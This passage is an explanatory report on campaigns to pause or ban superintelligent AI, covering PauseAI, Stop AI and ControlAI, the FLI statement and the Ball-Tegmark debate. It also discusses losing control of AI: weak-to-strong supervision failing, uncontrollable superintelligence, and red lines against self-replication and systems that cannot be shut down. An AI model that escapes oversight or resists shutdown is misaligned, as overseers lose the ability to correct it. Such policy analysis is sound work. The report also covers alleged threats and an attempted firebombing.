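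or less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The agency would therefore have to license a great many models that few people consider dangerous.

The rule for larger models is much stricter and bars developers from training them unless they can guarantee safety. A general-purpose model falls under this rule if it has more than 10^12 parameters, if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, or if its developers expect it to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The 2024 version used "expected to exceed GPT-4" instead of the exam score. The two thresholds are similar because GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU.

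The exam score identifies models that a compute limit misses, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scores about 91%. But someone has to predict the score before training starts, and a developer who wants permission has a strong incentive to predict a low one.

To enforce this, inspectors would track chips, visit data centres and chip factories, monitor electricity use and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI expects training to become feasible on home computers eventually, so it would also consider limiting the publication of better algorithms and efforts to improve chips. MIRI's draft agreement restricts algorithm research for the same reason, and PauseAI's British chapter generally defers to MIRI on treaty texts.

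PauseAI's proposed pause has no end date. Training of the larger models could resume once their safety was guaranteed, with oversight during each run. PauseAI does not define that guarantee, and in practice the agency would have to decide what counts as one. Developers could release a model only after independent testers had found no dangerous capabilities in it, although PauseAI adds that tests alone are not enough. It also wants "strong democratic control" over anything built. PauseAI says that if the alignment problem proves unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems, so what it calls a temporary pause could be permanent.

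By April 2026, PauseAI (2026) had added a veto to its plan that would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, for instance because they objected to its values. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the British chapter's organiser, explains that countries afraid of missing out on AI's benefits could use the veto to bargain for a share. The agency would control any superhuman AI before deployment and could use it to enforce the treaty. This would give one body extraordinary power, and the veto seems to cover only deployment, not the agency's own use of the system.

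### From five protesters to a thousand

About five people came to PauseAI's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced PauseAI protests at seven locations in six countries for 21 October that year. Supporters also planned to gather at Bletchley Park on 1 November, when the AI summit opened there, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023). In February 2024 members protested at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because the company had relaxed its ban on military uses. On 13 May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit, PauseAI held protests in 13 countries.

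These protests were small. When the organiser of PauseAI UK began working for the group nearly full time in 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. In a press release, PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The marchers wanted the heads of the leading companies to say publicly that they supported a pause. About half came with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the harms AI already causes. People with that concern had been among the harshest critics of the pause letter in 2023. Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down", as quoted in Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*

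The alliance was somewhat uneasy. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who believes superintelligence would kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, and who considers objections to its water use "dumb". Such a protester can march with an environmental campaigner, but the two would probably disagree about whether to keep using existing AI.

In September 2026 campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). A smaller protest that month drew about two dozen people outside a large software conference in San Francisco, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

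By then other organisations had joined the campaign. The campaign group Irreplaceable called a nationwide American walkout for 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement among the partners.

PauseAI's largest march so far went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) puts attendance at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported "hundreds". Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug led hundreds of people along a similar route. Their demands included limits on data centres, which use a lot of energy. PauseAI worries that its campaign will be absorbed into a general dislike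 of AI, and its own statements discuss only catastrophic risk and the pause.

The British chapter says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 300 in February, that rate predicts

300 × 2^(8.75 ÷ 7) ≈ 710

people by 21 November, which is consistent with both reports. But it hopes eventually to bring a million people to Westminster. From 1,000, that takes ten more doublings, or nearly six years. The chapter expects an AI disaster to bring people out sooner. The starting figure also flatters PauseAI, since half of the February marchers belonged to the other camp.

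### Arrests and hunger strikes

Stop AI used more confrontational methods. Its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police arrested three people at one of these protests in February 2025. That November, a member of the activists' legal defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena during an onstage interview. In December, the authorities jailed Reichstadter for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

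Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025, demanding that the company stop developing frontier AI. Within days Michaël Trazzi, who had made a documentary about California's SB 1047, and Denys Sheremet began another hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. They asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say his company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for health reasons, and Reichstadter ended his after about a month. Neither company agreed to the demands.

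The London demand was the better designed of the two, because a company that promises to stop only if its rivals stop gives up nothing while they continue. Its promise also makes it a little easier for them to make the same one. The February 2026 marchers asked company heads for a similar public statement.

PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. It uses protests mainly to show politicians how many people care, and it thinks blockades would frighten away the ordinary voters it wants to recruit. Many of its British members had never campaigned for anything before joining.

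### The break with PauseAI US

In 2026 PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US. Elmore had been attacking the character of people who work at AI companies, including some who work on safety. In a statement quoted in the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, PauseAI wrote that such attacks were incompatible with nonviolence and that it would not win "by vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table".

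Many participants in that discussion disliked this reasoning. One called it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as a kind of violence, since people need to judge whom they can trust. Another said Elmore had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of all AI company employees, which sounded to them like a demand for state violence. A third replied that wanting courts to punish people who endanger everyone on Earth is not a demand for state violence. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's place he would be "frantic to sever ties", though he did not endorse every reason the group gave.

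Elmore's defenders argued that a harsh voice makes moderate criticism seem normal. A sceptic answered that abrasive moral condemnation had not worked very well for animal welfare campaigners. Nobody offered evidence from AI campaigning. One participant partly blamed donors, claiming that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety work, had made PauseAI anxious about its reputation by refusing to pay for any advocacy.

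### Threats and violence

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Callers had told the police that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said the same day that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. The group denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

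On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. One, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said he stopped posting after its moderators told him it would.

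Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI also said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. One of its leaders, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of both groups, accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that anxious young people who hear that extinction is imminent may turn to extreme action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He also thought that ignoring people's concerns could lead to violence, as it had with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 19th century.

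A few dozen messages on an open server do not make PauseAI responsible for what their writer allegedly did. But Weiss-Blatt's argument does not depend on whether the writer was a member. Anyone can hear the claim that AI is about to kill everyone, because the groups have to make it publicly, and they cannot choose who acts on it. They can set rules, exclude people who break them and warn the police, and Stop AI says it did all three in Kirchner's case.

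### ControlAI's briefings

Since November 2024 ControlAI has asked British legislators for meetings, briefed them one by one on the risk of extinction, and invited them to sign a public statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes the group's strategy, which it calls the Direct Institutional Plan. ControlAI drafts policies, explains them to everyone involved in making laws, including civil servants and journalists, and asks each person to take a public position.

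California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported that more than 100 legislators had signed by December 2025. By 5 May 2026 the group had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office, and had 125 signatures. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the two houses at Westminster, about 6% of the roughly 1,450 members there, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Fortune (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July, so recruitment had probably slowed.

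The campaign asked the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, so signing did not necessarily mean supporting a ban. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* explains that the group first wanted to raise awareness and build a coalition, and later began urging the same people to support a prohibition. The group has since drafted a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced.

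ControlAI also works abroad. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti wrote that the group had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in total, and he credited its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti, Leahy and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute were among the witnesses in Canada. In the United States the group relies more on the public. It says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages asking their elected officials to support a ban.

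PauseAI also lobbies politicians. Its German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and PauseAI US held a demonstration on Capitol Hill in April 2026 alongside meetings with members of Congress. But PauseAI sees its main job as winning the voter support that ControlAI's arguments lack. It says that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with it at a conference in Brussels in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

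### Evidence of influence

The signatures ControlAI gathered from lawmakers are the best evidence that any of these groups changed minds. Miotti said in December 2025 that most lawmakers had still not heard about superintelligence, so many of those who signed after a briefing probably learned something from it. But legislators who accept a briefing are more likely to be sympathetic already, and they give up little by signing. The figures do not show how many would have come to the same view from the news.

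PauseAI UK's clearest claim to influence concerns Google DeepMind. In August 2025 the chapter published a letter from 63 British politicians accusing the company of breaking the safety promises it had made in Seoul. TIME, reporting on the letter, found that the company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months later the company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The politicians had wanted this kind of access, but Google has not said that the letter was the reason, and it may have planned to share the model anyway.

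The chapter can show more direct influence on what Parliament discussed. It proposed a debate on AI safety that took place in December 2025, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the DeepMind letter spoke. PauseAI also says its Brussels conference led Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's chief negotiators, to suggest conditional limits on developing models above certain capability thresholds. Benifei had worked on the Act for years and may have had the idea before the conference.

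There is much less evidence on whether the protests changed minds, because attendance measures how many convinced people turned up. According to PauseAI, some February marchers who had come because of AI's present harms ended the day supporting a pause. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* reports that its author left an activist training event thinking PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected. Both examples concern people who had already chosen to spend a day with the campaigners.

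## What did the October 2025 statement call for, and how was it received?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a 30-word call to ban the development of superintelligence. According to TIME, the organisers believed superintelligence could arrive in as little as one or two years, and they kept the text short to attract people with very different views. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told the magazine that AI companies would probably stop only if society widely realised it did not want what they were building.

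### The text

The signatories ask for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Because the ban would cover development, a company could not build such a system even for internal use.

The statement calls for a ban on superintelligence that lasts until two conditions are met. The first is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Scientists would have to agree on this before anyone built the system, and a superintelligence that most of them thought benevolent would not qualify if nobody could correct it or switch it off. The second is "strong public buy-in", so scientists could not lift the ban on their own. Both conditions are necessary, but as worded they may not be sufficient.

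The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists its supporters' concerns, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to national security risks and human extinction. The statement's declared aim is to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Aguirre thought that many people already held this view but did not feel free to say so.

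### What FLI left undefined

FLI's preamble and press release define superintelligence differently, and TIME reported a third definition from the organisers, a system that surpasses people at all useful tasks. If those tasks include physical work such as plumbing, the ban might not cover a model that surpassed everyone at thinking but had no body. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans".

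FLI did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how many could dissent before the consensus was no longer "broad". The international scientific report on AI safety might be one way to assess agreement, but its chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed the statement. It is also unclear how anyone would measure public buy-in. FLI released a poll of Americans alongside the statement, but a poll in one country could not show that people elsewhere accepted a technology that would affect them too.

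FLI did not name an enforcer either. Its president, Max Tegmark, hoped to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in", as quoted in O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak in* (2025). AI researchers had published a more specific call a month earlier, during the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025).

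Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in a 2026 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, wanted to prevent superintelligence "outright". Zvi Mowshowitz, who also signed, read the statement as forbidding any step that, under present conditions, had a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. "Prohibition" fits Russell's reading least well, though a rule that nobody may build something until it is shown to be safe can be described as either a prohibition or a safety requirement.

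### Who signed

Launch-day reports differed on how many people had signed the statement. AFP and TIME reported more than 700 signatories, The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800, and Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025) reported more than 1,000. The number rose quickly once the public could sign. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed over 15,000 the same day, and Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, recorded 32,214 soon afterwards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the figure above 50,000, and FLI had almost 65,000 by the end of October.

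In July 2026 the statement's own page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. By that count, about nine in ten signatures came in the first ten days. But in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) showed 134,015 signatures for the statement in its list of open letters. FLI does not explain the difference. The lower figure seems safer because the list also dates the statement a month too early.

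The AI scientists who signed included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in physics the year before. Steve Wozniak of Apple and Richard Branson of Virgin signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the actor Stephen Fry and the singer Kate Bush. Conservative commentators, religious leaders and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao also signed. Five Nobel laureates had signed at the launch and eight by the end of the month.

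People signed for different reasons. Tegmark, who spoke to many of the first signatories, said that Mullen saw losing control of AI as a national security threat, whether a foreign power or a machine overthrew the government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari thought superintelligence would probably break "the very operating system of human civilization", according to Hardin's press release. Nate Soares of MIRI would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

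Leo Gao was the only current OpenAI employee TIME named at the launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the company a "superintelligence research company", so Gao was asking for a ban on his employer's main goal. By the end of October, FLI had also cited researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, without saying how many.

Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign, and FLI named none of them as a supporter. Three of them had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but that statement did not require them to give anything up. Tegmark told O'Brien that he sympathised with them because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going".

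### Can a law define superintelligence?

The most detailed criticism came from Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He made these objections before joining OpenAI, where he was working by July 2026, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026). In November 2025, the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted a long debate between Ball and Tegmark, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

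Ball argued that banning superintelligence would require a legal definition that does not cover things people want. He described a future model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, speeds up much of science, including AI research, and writes code and reasons about law better than anyone. He expected such a model by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous, but many definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He feared that in practice legislators would allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because it sounded too scary.

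Tegmark replied that the vagueness was deliberate. He said people had agreed that they wanted to ban child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour", and that this agreement gave experts a reason to work out the details. The blogger Scott Alexander also defended statements of intent that come before a plan. Ball thought child labour was far easier to regulate, which is true, but this does not show that people should have drafted a statute before speaking out.

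At the debate Tegmark went further and said the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead list unacceptable outcomes, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. A developer would have to convince independent experts that its system was very unlikely to cause them, much as a drug company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He said nuclear regulators require a calculation showing that a reactor will melt down less than once in 10,000 years, and leave the design to the company.

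Tegmark's other example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but the FDA had kept it off the American market, and nearly all the victims were born abroad. These facts would have supported his argument better.

Ball answered that regulators rarely make anyone prove a negative. Aviation officials check that turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking for proof that a plane will never crash. He said nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected a regulator's remit to grow. He would oppose a law requiring nine Supreme Court justices to vote on whether each new model would take over the world, but he would not worry about the results. However, he thought a panel that included trade unions and other interest groups, voting on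 whether a model might eliminate jobs, could block a good one.

Tegmark agreed that this could happen. He said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a quantitative case that a model would not overthrow the government. That answers much of Ball's objection, but it differs from the statement people signed. It would replace broad scientific consensus with the judgement of a licensing agency's experts, and it had no step for public buy-in. In closing, Ball remarked that Tegmark had not spent much time defending the statement itself.

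One signatory, commenting on Mowshowitz's article as reposted at thezvi, had the opposite worry about the definition and argued that the ban should start earlier, at AI that matches humans, because such a system would need only more hardware to become superintelligent. If that is right, a government that waited for clear signs of superintelligence would act too late. Another reader agreed with the signatory but thought that fewer people would have signed a statement with the earlier threshold.

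### Who would be allowed to do the research?

Ball's more original objection was to the phrase "not lifted before". He said that to find out whether a superintelligence is safe, someone has to build at least large parts of it and test them under constraints. If the law allows only a specially licensed group to do this, that group gets a monopoly, which is global if the ban is international. He feared this more than losing a race with China. His worst case was a state run by a few people who controlled the technology, with a protected middle class below them and a large underclass of people with little say over their own lives.

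Ball said he would have stayed silent if FLI had written "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he assumed FLI had added the conditions to appeal to people like Ball.

Alexander questioned whether a ban would have to take the form Ball described, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Another participant, Simeon, pointed out that governments often ban unsafe technologies without creating a powerful central body, and thought developers could prove safety before building. Mowshowitz doubted that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things.

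Ball's dilemma is real if scientists can learn enough only from systems close to superintelligence. If better theory and experiments on weaker systems are enough, ordinary researchers could do the work under a ban, and no monopoly would be needed. MIRI's draft agreement avoids the monopoly by letting nobody build systems close to superintelligence during the halt. The statement is compatible with either approach.

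### Rivals

Ball also doubted that governments would achieve the international cooperation a ban needs, and thought the United States would lose a great deal by slowing down while others continued. One of Mowshowitz's readers predicted that a ban would last until secret military work in the United States, or visible progress in China, made it obvious that someone had gone ahead anyway.

Tegmark replied that there are two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military strength, and they can win it with powerful AI tools they control. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence nobody can control, which he called a "suicide race" that no government should want to win. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to forbid it out of self-interest. As evidence, he cited Elon Musk's account of warning senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would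 end up running the country. Tegmark added that China introduced AI regulations within a month. The story is second-hand, and only the timing links the warning to the regulations.

The argument works if both governments believe that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that thought it could keep control would still have a reason to race, and might not trust its rival's promise not to build it. Tristan Harris, another signatory, offered a more useful precedent, noting that Xi Jinping had asked Joe Biden for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. But that agreement concerned how two governments use AI, and a ban on development would also need a way to check on companies.

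### Lost benefits and the size of the risk

FLI said in its press release that the signatories wanted controllable tools for health, energy and education, and were not asking for AI development to slow down. Tegmark gave the examples of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars, which he thought could soon save over a million lives a year. He saw little to gain from building superintelligence in three years if people could do it safely in 20.

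Ball thought the tools and the superintelligence might be the same thing, because his hypothetical model would be enormously useful precisely by being able to do nearly every kind of intellectual work. He also thought that early rules lock in early mistakes. For example, the FDA's trials measure average results over large groups because its founders assumed that a disease is much the same in everyone. This method works badly for cancer, since tumours differ between patients, but a whole industry now depends on it. Mowshowitz's reader asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had scientific consensus and public support in advance.

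Mowshowitz responded to the complaint about lost benefits by arguing that the loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. On their own view, then, a sensible ban would sacrifice almost no benefits before it arrived. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, but it is weaker against Ball, who expected a ban to block a valuable model by 2030.

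Ball preferred to let people use a technology first, then settle harms in court and write standards based on experience. He conceded that courts cannot deal with the largest disasters. If someone used an OpenAI model to start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, the victims could bankrupt the company and still recover very little. For biological weapons, he would put checks elsewhere, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Tegmark asked who companies would pay "if we're all extinct". He thought that learning from mistakes had worked for cars, but that even one mistake with superintelligence would be too many.

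Ball and Tegmark also disagreed about whether AI that improves itself could escape its makers' control. Ball observed that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without setting off runaway growth. Tegmark said that humans had been part of each of those cycles and had limited its speed. Without them, he expected something closer to a nuclear chain reaction.

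Ball put the chance that AI takes control and kills large numbers of people at roughly 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do not regulate. He relied partly on a calculation he had made with MIT students about one popular plan, in which humans use weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. He said the plan failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. This is evidence against that plan, but another might work. The two men were estimating slightly different events, but their figures differ by a factor of about 9,000, which explains most of their disagreement about how useful a ban would be.

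### Hype and present harms

The complaint that talk of future machines distracts from present harms dominated the reaction to the pause letter but was less prominent in 2025. O'Brien raised the related question of whether worries about superintelligence feed the hype that helps companies sell their products. Tegmark accepted that much was overhyped but said AI had still advanced faster over the past four years than most people had predicted.

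Some people signed because of present harms. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained of AI that would "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. But a ban on superintelligence would not affect today's chatbots. Laws such as California's Senate Bill 243, which requires suicide-prevention safeguards on chatbots, address his complaint more directly. FLI supported both causes, welcoming that law in the same newsletter in which it celebrated the signatures.

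### The White House and the companies

The Trump administration's AI officials were hostile to the ideas behind the statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, had recently dismissed existential risk from AI, and that AI adviser David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" the week before. (FLI funds Transformer's publisher.) In August, Sacks had argued that the leading models were performing at similar levels and that no "godlike superintelligence" was pulling ahead (Fortune, 2025).

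Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, although FLI supported developing controllable AI tools. He later put a series of questions to safety advocates, and *AI 140*, a weekly review on the forum LessWrong, credited him with asking some of the right ones.

In their launch reports, TIME, AFP, Nolan and O'Brien quoted no reply from any of the companies the statement was aimed at. Altman had said in September that superintelligence could arrive within five years, and the leading developers kept working towards it.

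Two weeks after the statement's launch, Microsoft joined the companies pursuing superintelligence. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission", and that his new team would put human control ahead of maximum capability. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asked "what kind of AI does the world really want?" He shared some of the signatories' concerns, but they wanted the public to answer that question before anyone started building superintelligence.

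## Why did the demand change from a temporary pause to a prohibition?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted AI labs to stop one kind of training for six months. In October 2025 it wanted a ban on superintelligence, which would affect less of the industry's work than the pause but had no end date.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
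| What would stop | Training of the most powerful new systems | Development of superintelligence |
| Trigger | A system more powerful than GPT-4 | A system that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Duration | At least six months | Until both conditions for lifting the ban hold |
| Who must prove what | Labs and outside experts write protocols that make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the pause can end without them | Anyone who wants to build it needs broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
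| Addressee | All AI labs, and governments if the labs do not act quickly | Nobody by name, though a prohibition needs governments |

### What the differences mean in practice

An inspector could enforce a limit at GPT-4's level by comparing the compute of a planned training run with the estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations. But by October 2025, several companies had released models better than GPT-4, and some of these, such as DeepSeek-R1, had taken far less compute to train. If FLI had repeated its 2023 demand then, it would have been asking companies to return to a level the industry had already passed.

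Nobody sells a superintelligence, so a ban on building one would take no product off the market. But developers learn much of what a model can do only after training it, so a company could break the ban without meaning to. On If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares propose a draft treaty that also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, since nobody knows when further progress would produce it. That would let inspectors step in before anyone builds one, but it also makes the ban much broader.

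*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the same problem with any fixed limit on AI that does AI research. The researchers it covers disagreed about whether such limits would work, and even supporters saw difficulties. One of them said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with whether AI progress is about to run out of control. A former employee of a frontier lab called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". By that description, the 2023 limit was crude but fairly trustworthy, while the 2025 limit is closer to the real worry but leaves more to judgement.

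The new burden of proof built on two ideas in the pause letter, which the 2025 statement turned into conditions for lifting the prohibition. The Future of Life Institute had written in the letter that labs should develop powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", but it didn't make this a condition for ending the pause, which could run out regardless. It had also written that society must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but it gave the public no say in when training resumed.

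The 2023 request gave a handful of labs a deadline, and within two months FLI could report that none of them was slowing down. Failure is harder to see with the 2025 statement because it names nobody and has no deadline, so supporters can keep collecting signatures for years without anyone having clearly refused.

### The steps between the two texts

In 2024 ControlAI, the London group that lobbies legislators, proposed a 20-year ban on building superintelligence. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence during that period. They would then set up international institutions that could withstand rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers to build it. After that, scientists would have time to learn how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design.

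ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes national laws that would ban superintelligence and precursors such as automated AI research and hacking, and would license advanced AI development. Before running an AI, a company would have to demonstrate that the AI will not use forbidden capabilities. Testers can look for precursors well before anyone has built a superintelligence, which makes it easier to stop in time. But current models already do some AI research and find security flaws in software, so a strict version of these laws would restrict AI that people use today.

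A 20-year ban is in some ways a very long pause, but this one had the same target that FLI later chose. FLI knew about the plan because ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, presented it on the institute's podcast (Future of Life Institute, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*). FLI's executive director endorsed it in March 2025 in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He thought it would need even more political will than his own plan because it would put all frontier development under a single international body.

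Aguirre published his essay as a personal view, not as FLI's official position. He argues for a ban because he thinks people could not control a superintelligence at all, however many years safety research takes. He compares this to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the company would act too fast, and in too many ways, for the fern to direct it. He also cites Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs as many "knobs and dials" as the thing it controls has ways of varying.

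Aguirre concedes that the formal results are less rigorous than proofs in pure mathematics. The analogy is also incomplete, because shareholders control companies whose daily work they can't follow. But they rely on courts and the power to dismiss managers, and it is unclear what would play the same role for a superintelligence.

Aguirre's essay separates AI that governments should prohibit from AI they should manage. To prevent superintelligence, governments would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The compute cap is about 50 times GPT-4's estimated total. Aguirre set it above the compute used for any model trained by then, so developers could have kept everything they had built. He would count compute more strictly than the European Commission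 does. If a small model learned from a larger one's outputs, its total would include the compute used to train the larger model.

He admits that a fixed cap might not stay useful for long. In a study of image recognition that he cites, the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, one that needed the full 10^27 operations at the start would need, five years later, only

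10^27 ÷ 2.5^5 ≈ 10^25 operations

An international agency could lower the cap to compensate, or raise it if developers could offer something close to proof of safety.

Aguirre would regulate AI below the caps according to whether it is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could train a system like AlphaFold, which is strong only in intelligence, without telling anyone. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve the safety plan before training began. Its developer would be liable for harm even if nobody proved negligence, and in the worst cases executives could face criminal penalties. He hoped this liability would discourage companies from building such systems while regulators were still writing the rules.

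In September 2025 another campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, brought the idea of international bans to the UN. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by then, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

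The Global Call for AI Red Lines calls on governments to prohibit particular uses and behaviours of AI, regardless of how generally intelligent the system is. It gives examples without endorsing any of them. Governments might forbid AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, or ban its use for mass surveillance. They might also forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. A treaty would set out the bans, governments would license developers and punish violations, and an international body would check compliance.

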